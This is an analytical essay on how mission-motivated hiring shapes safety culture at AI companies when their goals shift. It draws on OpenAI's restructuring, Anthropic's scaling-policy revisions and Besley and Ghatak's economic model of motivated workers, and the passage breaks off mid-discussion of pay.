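# How mission-motivated hiring affects safety culture when an organisation's goals shift

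## Safety missions at AI companies and what counts as a change of goal

Mission-motivated hiring means recruiting people who care about what an organisation achieves as well as what it pays them. Charities, hospitals and armies have long hired this way. Some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence do it too, because their founders think the product could do catastrophic harm and want colleagues who share that worry. The companies rely partly on these employees to test new models carefully, object when a release looks rash and sometimes refuse to take part.

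The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Critics accuse both of drifting from the goals that attracted their early staff, and both deny it. Much of that argument depends on what people mean by a goal and a change of goal, so a few definitions come first.

A mission is whatever features of an organisation's work make people value its success beyond the money they earn from it. Anthropic has written one into its certificate of incorporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law requires the company to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects.

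A motivated worker gains something personally, apart from pay, when the employer's mission succeeds. Anthropic reportedly tries to find out at interview who these people are. Fortune (2026), passing on a report by the news site Axios, described the question: how would the candidate feel if the company one day gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero? Anyone who could honestly live with that has a stake in the mission separate from the shares. (A candidate can also guess which answer the interviewer wants, which limits what the question reveals.)

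Safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that decide how an organisation treats risk when nobody is enforcing a rule, is harder to observe. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a possible example when he announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. One decision by a chief executive doesn't establish a culture, but it is the sort of behaviour the term describes.

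An internal check is anything inside an organisation that can slow, alter or stop a risky decision by its leaders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, contains several. A Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or release a model. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or not, and choose who receives the report. Approving decisions is part of the officer's job, whereas the reporting channel depends on someone choosing to use it.

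### How safety became a reason to join

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A researcher choosing between employers could fairly read that as a promise to put the safe development of AGI ahead of building it first. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

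Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the small community of people working on AI safety. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to find ways to do the most good.

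Amodei has since made recruitment part of Anthropic's theory of how it improves the world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, safety-minded recruits work carefully inside the company, and their choice of employer also gives rivals a reason to be more careful. But if the company drops a practice, the people who joined because of it lose part of what they joined for.

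### Three events that go by one name

When people complain that a company's mission has shifted, they may have any of three quite different things in mind.

In a formal change of goal, the organisation adopts a new stated goal or legal form. The change is dated and documented, so anyone can compare the old text with the new. That makes it easy to prove but hard to interpret, because an organisation can rewrite its purpose and carry on exactly as before.

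Another kind of change is a re-ranking, in which the goals stay the same but their order changes. For example, a laboratory that has always wanted both to be safe and to stay at the front of the field might begin to choose the front when it cannot have both. It could do this without editing any document, so the evidence lies in decisions where the goals conflict, such as whether to hold back a finished model. That evidence is hard to interpret because the same ranking can produce different decisions in different circumstances. A company that cares about safety as much as it ever did might refuse to pause on its own today, though it once would have, because it now expects its rivals to carry on.

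In the last case, staff discover that the goal was never what they thought it was. This is not strictly a mission shift if the term means a change in what an organisation pursues or how it ranks its goals, judged by its actions as well as its statements. But workers act on what they believe, so an engineer who learns that a three-year-old promise always had an escape clause has much the same reason to lose heart as one whose employer has just broken a promise. The reason may even be stronger, because the discovery also casts doubt on the employer's other promises.

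### OpenAI's new structure and its shorter mission

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI finished reorganising its ownership. The profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and held shares worth about $130 billion, a stake of about 26% according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Microsoft, an early investor, got 27%. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

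The stated mission changed at about the same time. American nonprofits describe their mission each year in a tax return called Form 990. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), which Altman signed three weeks after the reorganisation, gave it as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new wording omitted the word "safely" and the disclaimer about money.

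OpenAI presents the restructuring as a change to its financing, not its goal. The chair of its board, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new arrangement is simpler and gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". In a statement before the deal closed, OpenAI had argued that the change would let it raise the capital its mission required. It added that its core mission remained the same and that the new corporation's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions.

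Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, spotted the edit while reviewing the tax return. He reads it as a sign that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on safety, and notes that it coincided with a turn towards profit. Fortune (2026) linked this worry to investors with a share of the profits joining the board. Some former employees had already argued in a court brief that the nonprofit should keep control.

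The missing word is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had used the shorter sentence in its charter since 2018 and staff already knew it when it appeared in the tax return. The other deletion seems to be stronger evidence, because it matches a real change in the company. OpenAI has just lifted its limits on outside capital and given one investor more than a quarter of its shares, so it can no longer easily describe itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return.

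The Foundation still controls OpenAI in late 2026. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In June OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing (AP, 2026). The Foundation's control may be limited in practice, because only two of its 11 directors do not also sit on the corporation's board, by the count in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment marking the first anniversary of the deal. One of the two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September, about six weeks before its agreement with California's attorney general required it to add such a director. The assessment graded this part "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit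 control, but not the intent".

OpenAI has clearly made a formal change. It is harder to tell from outside whether it has re-ranked its goals, partly because the boards overlap. When the same people decide for both the charity and the business, outsiders rarely see one overrule the other.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy originally set out increasing levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that had to be in place before a model reached each level. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

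Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Williams and Freund, who compared the old and new texts for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards in the first group, but moved security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model to the second. In exchange, it agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The policy still provides for a pause, but in narrower form. Anthropic says it will delay a very capable model as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them can show strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

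In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason for the change. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to build safeguards while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which bears on internal checks. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached the next capability level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it, which put the staff who ran the tests in an awkward position.

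Williams and Freund at first took a "rather negative" view of the change but came to see it more favourably, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they point out that the new reports rely largely on the company's self-assessment. They also describe a complaint that Anthropic had let its promise look more binding than it was. The policy had contained an escape clause from the beginning, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency" but from the second version covered any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

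So readers can classify the same revision differently. It is a formal change to the policy because the text changed, though the company's legal purpose did not. Someone who thinks Anthropic now puts keeping up with rivals ahead of stopping unilaterally will regard it as a re-ranking, but Anthropic replies that its priorities are the same and its circumstances have changed. Someone who learned of the escape clause only in 2026 will regard it as a discovery. One critic, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF*, makes a broader charge of this last kind, accusing Anthropic's leaders of misleading stakeholders, and advises employees and recruits to treat the company "more like a normal frontier AI lab".

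Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even when the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026, update log). Version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026, policy web page). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company disclosed it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, a judgement it based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Under version 3.4, meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to a list of its own measures, including outside review of its Risk Reports, but security against hostile states remains a recommendation even at this threshold.

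Nine days later Anthropic's shares began trading, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the prospectus that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay counts against that reading, and so does the transfer of staff that came with it. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others were moving from the teams that build the models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely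 more than a few months apart. But the shares rose about 7% on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded, and the episode is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if investors objected.

The delay was also at the discretion of Anthropic's leaders. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to train can point to a rule if there is one, but where leaders have discretion, the employee has to be willing to speak up and able to persuade them. Anthropic's policy relies on that willingness in places. For example, it includes the argument that staff who have read the full Risk Reports can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. The company used to promise the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has promised it to at least 200 of its employees, who now number more than 5,000. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted copy.

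Many of those readers took the job because of what they understood the company's purpose to be. If the checks depend on people who joined for a mission, how does a change in that mission affect them?

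## What the economic model of motivated workers predicts

The standard economic model for this question comes from Besley and Ghatak's 2005 paper *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, which works out how an employer should pay people who care what their work achieves. They were thinking mainly of schools, hospitals and government departments, though they also mention the Body Shop, a cosmetics chain that publicly opposed animal testing. Their model implies that when an employer's goals move away from those of its staff, some people will leave, those who stay will make less effort, and the employer will come to recruit a different kind of person. The algebra is short, and it also shows when each prediction fails.

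### How pay and mission produce effort

One employer hires one worker for one project, which either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from any pay, θ to the worker. Someone who works only for money has a θ of zero.

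The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so it can't pay for effort directly. Instead it pays a fixed wage, w, and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. The worker has no savings to put at risk, so the employer can't pay less than w after a failure.

The worker chooses e to make w + e(b + θ) − e²/2 as large as possible. A little more effort brings in b + θ and costs e, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

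e = b + θ

In the model, a unit of mission motivation produces as much effort as a unit of bonus, but the employer pays only for the bonus.

The employer's own payoff is e(π − b) − w. A higher bonus makes success more likely, but the employer also has to pay it on successes it would have had anyway. These effects balance at b = (π − θ)/2. If the worker values success more than the employer does, that expression is negative and the best bonus is zero, so the full rule is:

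b = max(0, (π − θ)/2)

So far the worker has had nowhere better to go. Now suppose the worker has an outside option, meaning the best alternative job counting both pay and mission, and call its value u. At the chosen level of effort, the present job is worth w + (b + θ)²/2. If that is less than u, the employer has to raise the bonus until the two are equal:

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

Effort is then √(2(u − w)), which does not depend on θ. A worker who cares about the mission therefore works exactly as hard as one who doesn't, but accepts a bonus smaller by θ, which is the wage discount. Restating the model in a lecture, *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, Ghatak (2026) remarked that in this case the bonus "simply taxes away the agent's motivation payoff".

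Besley and Ghatak think these two rules explain some findings about American hospitals. For-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do. When competition grew, nonprofit hospitals began to tie top managers' pay more closely to financial results, as they would have to if their managers had gained better options elsewhere. The pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that nonprofits avoid bonuses because good care is hard to measure.

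### Why like matches with like

The model has two missions and plain profit-seeking. Suppose one company puts safety first, another puts speed first, and each mission has supporters among the workers. A worker's θ is 0.3 at the company whose mission they share and 0.1 at the other. Success is worth 0.6 to either company, and w is zero.

In a well-matched pair, the employer gets 0.203 and the worker 0.101, compared with 0.123 and 0.061 in a mismatched pair. If two companies had each hired the worker who shared the other's mission, either could offer the worker who shared its own mission a deal that left both of them better off, so the arrangement wouldn't last. Besley and Ghatak prove this for the general case. For neither company to want a swap, each worker would have to cost more to hire than the other, which is impossible. The only stable outcome pairs employers with workers of their own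 type, including profit-seeking employers with workers who only want the money.

The matched worker also gets a smaller bonus (0.15 instead of 0.25) and makes more effort (0.45 instead of 0.35). So among organisations with missions, the ones paying the largest bonuses should get the least effort. This is because employers need large bonuses where the mission match is poor, not because bonuses discourage effort.

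### What happens when θ falls

When the employer's mission shifts, a well-matched worker becomes poorly matched, and their θ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The fall has the same effect in the model whether it comes from a formal change, a re-ranking or a discovery.

For now, suppose the shift brings the employer no gain, so π stays at 0.6.

| Situation | Bonus | Effort | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
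|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift (θ = 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.203 |
| After it (θ = 0.1), old bonus | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| After it, best new bonus if the worker has nowhere else to go | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0.123 |
| After it, bonus that matches an outside option of 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.120 |

The model's first prediction is that effort falls by almost half if the employer keeps the bonus unchanged. A later section covers how well tests have supported this prediction.

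The second prediction is that the worker may leave after the shift. Suppose the worker has had another offer all along, worth 0.08. Before the shift, the job was worth 0.101, so the worker stayed. Afterwards, the job is worth 0.031 at the old bonus, so the worker leaves. Because the other offer has not improved, a company looking only at what its rivals pay would not see the departure coming.

The employer can prevent it by doubling the bonus to 0.30. Effort is then 0.40, a ninth below where it started. This is still higher than the 0.35 the employer would get from someone with no other offers, because the threat of leaving forces up the bonus, which raises effort. So when good workers are scarce, losing the mission changes pay more than effort.

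In a very tight labour market, the shift in goals changes pay but not effort. Suppose the outside option is worth 0.125, which is more than the original job would have paid without matching it. Effort is then 0.50 both before and after the shift, while the bonus rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The worker is no worse off, because the employer has to match the outside offer either way, but the employer's payoff halves from 0.20 to 0.10. With no outside offers, the worker and employer share the loss. So companies whose staff could most easily go elsewhere have the most to lose, at least financially, from disappointing them.

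This makes the first prediction hard to check. If people at an AI company work as hard as ever after its goals change, an observer can't tell whether they still believe in the company or whether it now pays them enough to make up for the change.

### When the employer gains anyway

Leaders presumably change goals because they expect to gain from it, so π should rise as θ falls. With no binding outside option, the employer's payoff is (π + θ)²/4 − w. In the example, π + θ was 0.9 before the shift. With θ down to 0.1, the employer gains if the new π is above 0.8, a third more than its old value. (It must also stay below 0.9, because the model requires π + θ to be less than 1.) An outside option of 0.08 doesn't change this threshold, because the worker's payoff is already 0.101 when π is 0.8.

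If the new π is 0.85, the best bonus is 0.375, effort is 0.475 and the employer's payoff rises from 0.203 to 0.226. Total effort is higher than before, even though the worker cares only a third as much. The bonus now produces almost four fifths of that effort, up from a third, and the mission produces the rest.

The worker's payoff also rises, from 0.101 to 0.113. As long as the worker has no better offer and the employer values success more than the worker does, effort and both payoffs depend on π + θ, so they rise and fall together. An employer that adjusts the bonus properly therefore can't profit from a mission shift at its worker's expense. But the calculation counts only the employer and the worker, so if the old mission was to protect the public from a dangerous product, the public's loss is included only to the extent that the worker minded it.

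By the same arithmetic, motivated staff can make an organisation slower to change. An ordinary company, whose staff have a θ of zero, will adopt any plan that raises π. A plan that lifts π from 0.6 to 0.75 would raise its payoff from 0.090 to 0.141. At a company with a mission, the same plan might also cut θ from 0.3 to 0.1. The payoff would then fall from 0.203 to 0.181, and sensible leaders would reject the plan. In an earlier and less technical article, *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services*, Besley and Ghatak (2003) described mission-oriented organisations as "conservative and slow moving" for this reason. They were discussing public services that needed reform, where slowness is mostly a drawback, but someone who hires safety-minded researchers as a safeguard may want it.

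The same problem arises when donors offer an organisation funds on condition that it changes its mission. In Besley and Ghatak's model, such funding has a hidden drawback, because the staff (and possibly the managers) lose motivation and the organisation becomes less productive. Investors who press an AI company to be more commercial would presumably face something similar, though they may well think the change is worth the lost productivity.

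This check is limited, however. Workers in the model don't argue with the boss or refuse orders. The leaders restrain themselves because they foresee that people will work less hard, so leaders who don't foresee this aren't restrained. The check also weakens if success depends less on human effort. Ghatak lists the effect of AI on motivated workers as an open question and suggests that the tasks left to people will be increasingly "mission-intensive", which would make their motivation matter more. At an AI company, the opposite seems at least as plausible, because leaders have less to fear from a discouraged workforce if AI systems do much of the work.

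Besley and Ghatak also show that if the contract can specify the mission, the employer may do best to choose a compromise between its own ideal and the worker's. In their example, each side loses half the square of the mission's distance from its ideal. Suppose the ideals are 0.6 apart, and success under a side's own ideal is worth 0.6 to the employer and 0.3 to the worker. If the employer insists on its own ideal, the worker's value from success, θ, is only 0.12, effort is 0.36 and the employer's payoff is 0.130. At the midpoint, each side loses only 0.045, because the squared loss is small for short distances. Effort rises to 0.405 and the employer's payoff to 0.164, with a smaller bonus.

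But if nobody can enforce the mission, the employer will choose the one it prefers once the worker has signed. Workers who expect this will be reluctant to join, and those who don't will lose motivation later. Besley and Ghatak see this as a reason for having trustees and nonprofit status, which are covered later with the other safeguards.

### The short run and the long run

The slump in effort may be temporary. Besley and Ghatak describe a government department whose political leaders change at an election. Productivity and morale fall because the officials joined to pursue a different mission. The loss can disappear over time as some of them leave and people who like the new mission replace them.

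The third prediction is that the employer will look for a different kind of recruit. In the worked example, suppose π stays at 0.6 and workers have an outside option worth 0.08. The employer's payoff is 0.120 if it keeps the disappointed worker, and 0.080 if it hires someone who only wants money and has to be paid a bonus of 0.40. If it can find someone who feels as strongly about the new mission as the old worker did about the old one, its payoff returns to 0.203. The disappointed worker is therefore worth keeping only until the employer can hire a believer in the new mission. Besley and Ghatak quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who noted that one way to change an organisation is to have it recruit professionals "whose values are congenial to those desiring the change".

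Replacing staff restores productivity, but it does not restore the internal check. The new staff work towards the new goal and would lose motivation if anyone tried to restore the old mission, which now deters the organisation from changing back. A company that had replaced its cautious researchers with people eager to ship products would find it hard to become cautious again.

Besley and Ghatak support their model with one historical example, the British public sector. They say motivation there fell in the 1980s as Margaret Thatcher's government tried to change what public organisations were for. Unemployment was high, so staff had few alternatives and their employers felt little need to offer better incentives. In the 1990s full employment returned and private wages rose, and the public sector began to consider bonus schemes like those in business. This sequence matches the model's distinction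 between slack and tight labour markets. But they fitted the example to the model afterwards, and governments had other reasons to like performance pay.

### Work that a bonus can't reach

The analysis so far assumes a single task whose success the employer can see, but much safety work doesn't fit that assumption. A tester who reports finding no dangerous behaviour in a model may have searched for weeks or given up after an hour, and the two reports can look the same.

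Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how bonuses for measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Their main example is teaching, where pupils' scores on a standard test are easy to measure but their curiosity is not. If a school pays teachers by test results, they will spend more time on what the test covers, as intended, but less on everything else.

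Ghatak's lecture combines this with the motivated worker. The worker now divides effort between a measured task, which earns the bonus, and an unmeasured one, which doesn't, and cares equally about both. A number γ (gamma) stands for how far the two tasks compete: the higher it is, the more tiring each becomes when the worker does more of the other. Solving for the worker's best choice gives:

measured effort = (b + (1 − γ)θ) / (1 − γ²)

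unmeasured effort = ((1 − γ)θ − γb) / (1 − γ²)

The bonus has a minus sign in the second formula because it draws effort away from the unmeasured task, which the worker does only out of conviction. (Ghatak's slide omits one term of this formula, but the omission doesn't affect the argument.)

This calculation sets γ at 0.25 and keeps the bonuses from the one-task example. Those bonuses are no longer exactly the best for the employer, but they show the direction in which effort changes. Before the mission shift, measured effort is 0.40 and unmeasured effort is 0.20. When θ falls to 0.1 and the bonus stays at 0.15, measured effort drops to 0.24 and unmeasured effort to 0.04. The employer sees that output is down and doubles the bonus. Measured effort then returns to 0.40, but unmeasured effort falls to zero.

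If the measured task is shipping a product and the unmeasured task is checking it for dangers, the company's figures now look the same as before the shift, but nobody is checking. Most of the damage came from the loss of motivation. The bonus ended what checking remained and hid the damage from anyone watching output.

Abolishing the bonus would help only a little. With a flat salary and a θ of 0.1, unmeasured effort is 0.08, which is the most this worker will give under any bonus on the measured task and far below the original 0.20. Holmstrom and Milgrom nonetheless recommend flat pay in some cases. Leaving aside the cost of making a worker bear risk, their formula sets the best bonus at the value of measured effort minus γ times the value of unmeasured effort. With γ at 0.25, there should be no bonus once unmeasured effort is four times as valuable as measured effort. If attention to one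 task comes entirely at the expense of the other, and the unmeasured task is essential, any bonus is a mistake. But Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. A flat salary protects unmeasured work only if staff have their own reasons to do it, and a mission shift removes some of those reasons.

The recommendation also assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work done. An employer that has made safety a lower priority will value that work less and see less reason to limit bonuses.

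As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and paying bonuses only in the first. An AI company could do this by having a separate team on flat salaries do the testing. That would protect the testing, but not the care an engineer takes while building the model, because that care can't be separated from the engineer's job.

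These results depend on the tasks competing. If doing one makes the other easier, as when careful testing turns up faults that would have slowed down the product anyway, γ is negative and a bonus for shipping also increases testing. With γ at −0.25, the same mission shift still cuts unmeasured effort from 0.44 to 0.17, and doubling the bonus raises it only to 0.21.

Bonuses can also grow without a change of mission. In the model in *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015), companies compete for talented people but can't tell in advance who is talented. A steep bonus appeals most to those who expect to earn it, so each company makes its bonuses steeper than would otherwise be sensible, to attract these people and put off the rest. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that this draws effort away from "long-term investments, risk management, and cooperation", even though workers' own motivation stays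 the same. So when safety work declines at a company competing fiercely for talent, a change of goals may not be the cause, because the competition could be enough to explain the decline.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only one worker, so there are no colleagues to persuade, warn or organise. In Albert Hirschman's terms, it includes exit (leaving) but not voice (staying and objecting). It also doesn't allow θ to be negative, so the least enthusiastic worker is indifferent to success. The 2005 model doesn't cover a worker who comes to think an employer's project is dangerous and so wants it to fail.

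The model also treats θ as fixed for each pairing of worker and mission, although colleagues influence each other. Besley and Ghatak (2023) dropped this assumption in a later draft, *The Evolution of Motivation*. New recruits arrive caring only about money, and some of them pick up the mission from colleagues. The company, which wants only profit, decides each period whether to pay the cost of maintaining the mission. It does so only if the share of motivated staff is high enough for their extra effort to cover that cost. Above this threshold the motivated share grows until it includes everyone, and below it the share shrinks to zero. Besley and Ghatak describe the workers as having "soft power" over what the company pursues. The mission survives a takeover by a purely commercial owner only if the motivated share has already passed the threshold. By the same logic, very fast hiring could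 push a company back below the threshold, though the draft doesn't model growth.

Besley and Ghatak's example of a mission that survived was Ben & Jerry's, the politically outspoken ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. It is no longer a good example. In September 2025 Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned, saying that the brand had lost its independence to speak out (Fortune, 2025). By January 2026 six of the eight members of the board that controlled its social mission had gone, three of them because of new term limits that applied retroactively, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). This is consistent with the model if the mission had become more expensive for the owner or the staff had become less committed. But Greenfield credited much of the brand's long independence to the merger agreement, which had written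 the mission into the company's governance. If he is right, the contract provided at least some of the protection that Besley and Ghatak attributed to the staff.

In a newer model by Cabrales and Hauk, a company's sense of purpose fades unless the company keeps investing in it, and companies invest only as much as is profitable. A mission could therefore fade without anyone deciding to drop it.

The 2005 model also assumes that employers know exactly what each worker cares about. In reality they have to guess, and Ghatak lists how to select people who are both able and motivated as an open question. Pay could help with that selection. In the worked example, the original job came with a bonus of 0.15. That job is worth about 0.011 to someone who cares only about money (θ = 0), so they would turn it down if they had an outside option worth 0.08, however well they could talk about the mission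 at interview. With a bonus of 0.40, the same person would be willing to take it.

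## Who joins, and whether they accept lower pay

A company that advertises its mission relies on self-selection, in which people sort themselves among employers according to their own preferences. Pay determines how strict the sorting is. Suppose an engineer can earn $400,000 a year at an ordinary software company, and a safety-minded AI company offers $350,000. The engineer will accept only if the AI job's non-financial benefits are worth at least $50,000 a year more to them. If the AI company also offers $400,000, anyone who likes its mission even slightly will accept. If it offers $450,000, people who don't care about the mission will accept too.

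Economists call the $50,000 a compensating differential, a gap in pay that balances another difference between two jobs. Employers usually have to pay extra for night shifts, and they can pay less for work that people find meaningful. When people accept the gap for the sake of a mission, it is the wage discount described earlier. The discount screens applicants only if the job pays less than the other jobs they could get.

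Even then, some people who aren't motivated by the mission get through. Researchers also like clever colleagues and access to large amounts of computing power, which big technology companies were already using to attract them in 2024 (Lazzaro, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). And a person with no better offer loses nothing by accepting low pay.

### What people give up for a mission

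The simplest evidence compares pay at nonprofits and for-profit firms. Morduch and Szafarz (2019), in *Altruism and Occupational Choice*, cite a 2007 American government survey in which professionals and managers at nonprofits earned an average of $34.24 an hour, 18% less than the $41.86 their counterparts at for-profit firms earned. Across all jobs, the gap was only about 3% in more recent figures, and nonprofit colleges and universities paid more than for-profit ones. Morduch and Szafarz also cite Leete, and Ruhm and Borkoski, who argue that most American nonprofit jobs don't pay less once the comparison allows for differences between the workers.

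These comparisons can't separate the effect of the mission from the other differences between a charity and a bank, but experiments can better isolate it. In *Pro-Social Missions and Worker Motivation* (2014), Fehrler and Kosfeld let people in a laboratory choose between a job tied to a cause they favoured and another that was better for them financially. Roughly a third chose the job tied to the cause.

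*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports field experiments on two online marketplaces for freelance work. Burbano told randomly chosen applicants about the employer's social responsibility. On one of the sites, those applicants asked for 44% less money than applicants who weren't told. The jobs were short, though, and some applicants may have taken the message as a sign that this client would treat them fairly.

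Krueger, Metzger and Wu's working paper *The Sustainability Wage Gap* used Swedish administrative records to study pay in ordinary employment. It found that people earned about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors, and that the gap was wider among highly skilled workers. The workers were not randomly assigned to employers, so part of the gap may have causes other than sustainability.

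I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers for AI companies, whose staff are unusual and whose pay is enormous.

The laboratory result suggests that people vary widely in how much pay they will give up for a mission. If a third of candidates will accept less and the rest won't, an employer that needs 50 people can hire them all from that third and pay below the market rate. An employer that needs 5,000 may run out of such candidates and have to offer the market rate, probably even to those who would have accepted less.

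### Why a committed worker may still want the money

Morduch and Szafarz distinguish the compensating differential from what they call labour donation, in which people work for less than they could get because they want the organisation to have the difference. People can instead support a cause by taking the best-paid job available and giving money away, which effective altruists call earning to give.

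In Morduch and Szafarz's model, whether an altruist does more good by working for a nonprofit or donating to it depends partly on how much money they have to spare. An altruist with little to spare does the most good by working for the nonprofit, even at a low wage. One who can afford large gifts may do more for it by working elsewhere and donating. Two equally committed people can therefore make opposite choices about pay.

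This matters for Anthropic because many of its early staff came from effective altruism. A pay cut at a charity leaves more money for its work, but at a company with outside shareholders, some of the saving goes to them, so a committed employee might reasonably take full pay and donate it. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Before the company listed, Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, valued that pledge at between $80 billion and $165 billion. The pledges aren't legally binding, but if people keep them, high pay and strong motivation can go together.

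### Recruits who said they came for the mission

Some of the most direct testimony about why people join comes from those who later felt let down. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court in California for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing over what he called the betrayal of its nonprofit mission. According to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, the twelve accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. Most had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy.

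The court refused permission, explaining that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues it had to resolve at that stage. The court did not decide whether the former employees were right.

The account of twelve people who left OpenAI and then took a public position shows that the nonprofit mission mattered to at least some of the people doing the safety work. These twelve can't represent everyone OpenAI hired, and they described their reasons for joining after falling out with the company, when people can easily remember themselves as more idealistic than they were.

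Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 suggests the same thing. He had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, but resigned over safety and joined Anthropic within weeks. Lazzaro noted that the new job sounded almost identical to the old one. That makes the employer's attitude to safety a likelier reason for the move than the work itself, though pay could also have played some part.

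### Does similar pay mean that staff don't care?

Some observers infer from pay that safety matters little to most of Anthropic's staff. They reason that if staff valued the company's focus on safety, it could hire them for less than OpenAI does, but the two companies seem to offer similar pay to people of similar skill.

The argument includes a forecast that Anthropic's leaders would face a revolt if they knowingly reduced the value of the company's shares, for instance by letting safety limit how fast it built larger models. The revolt would resemble the one at OpenAI in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman.

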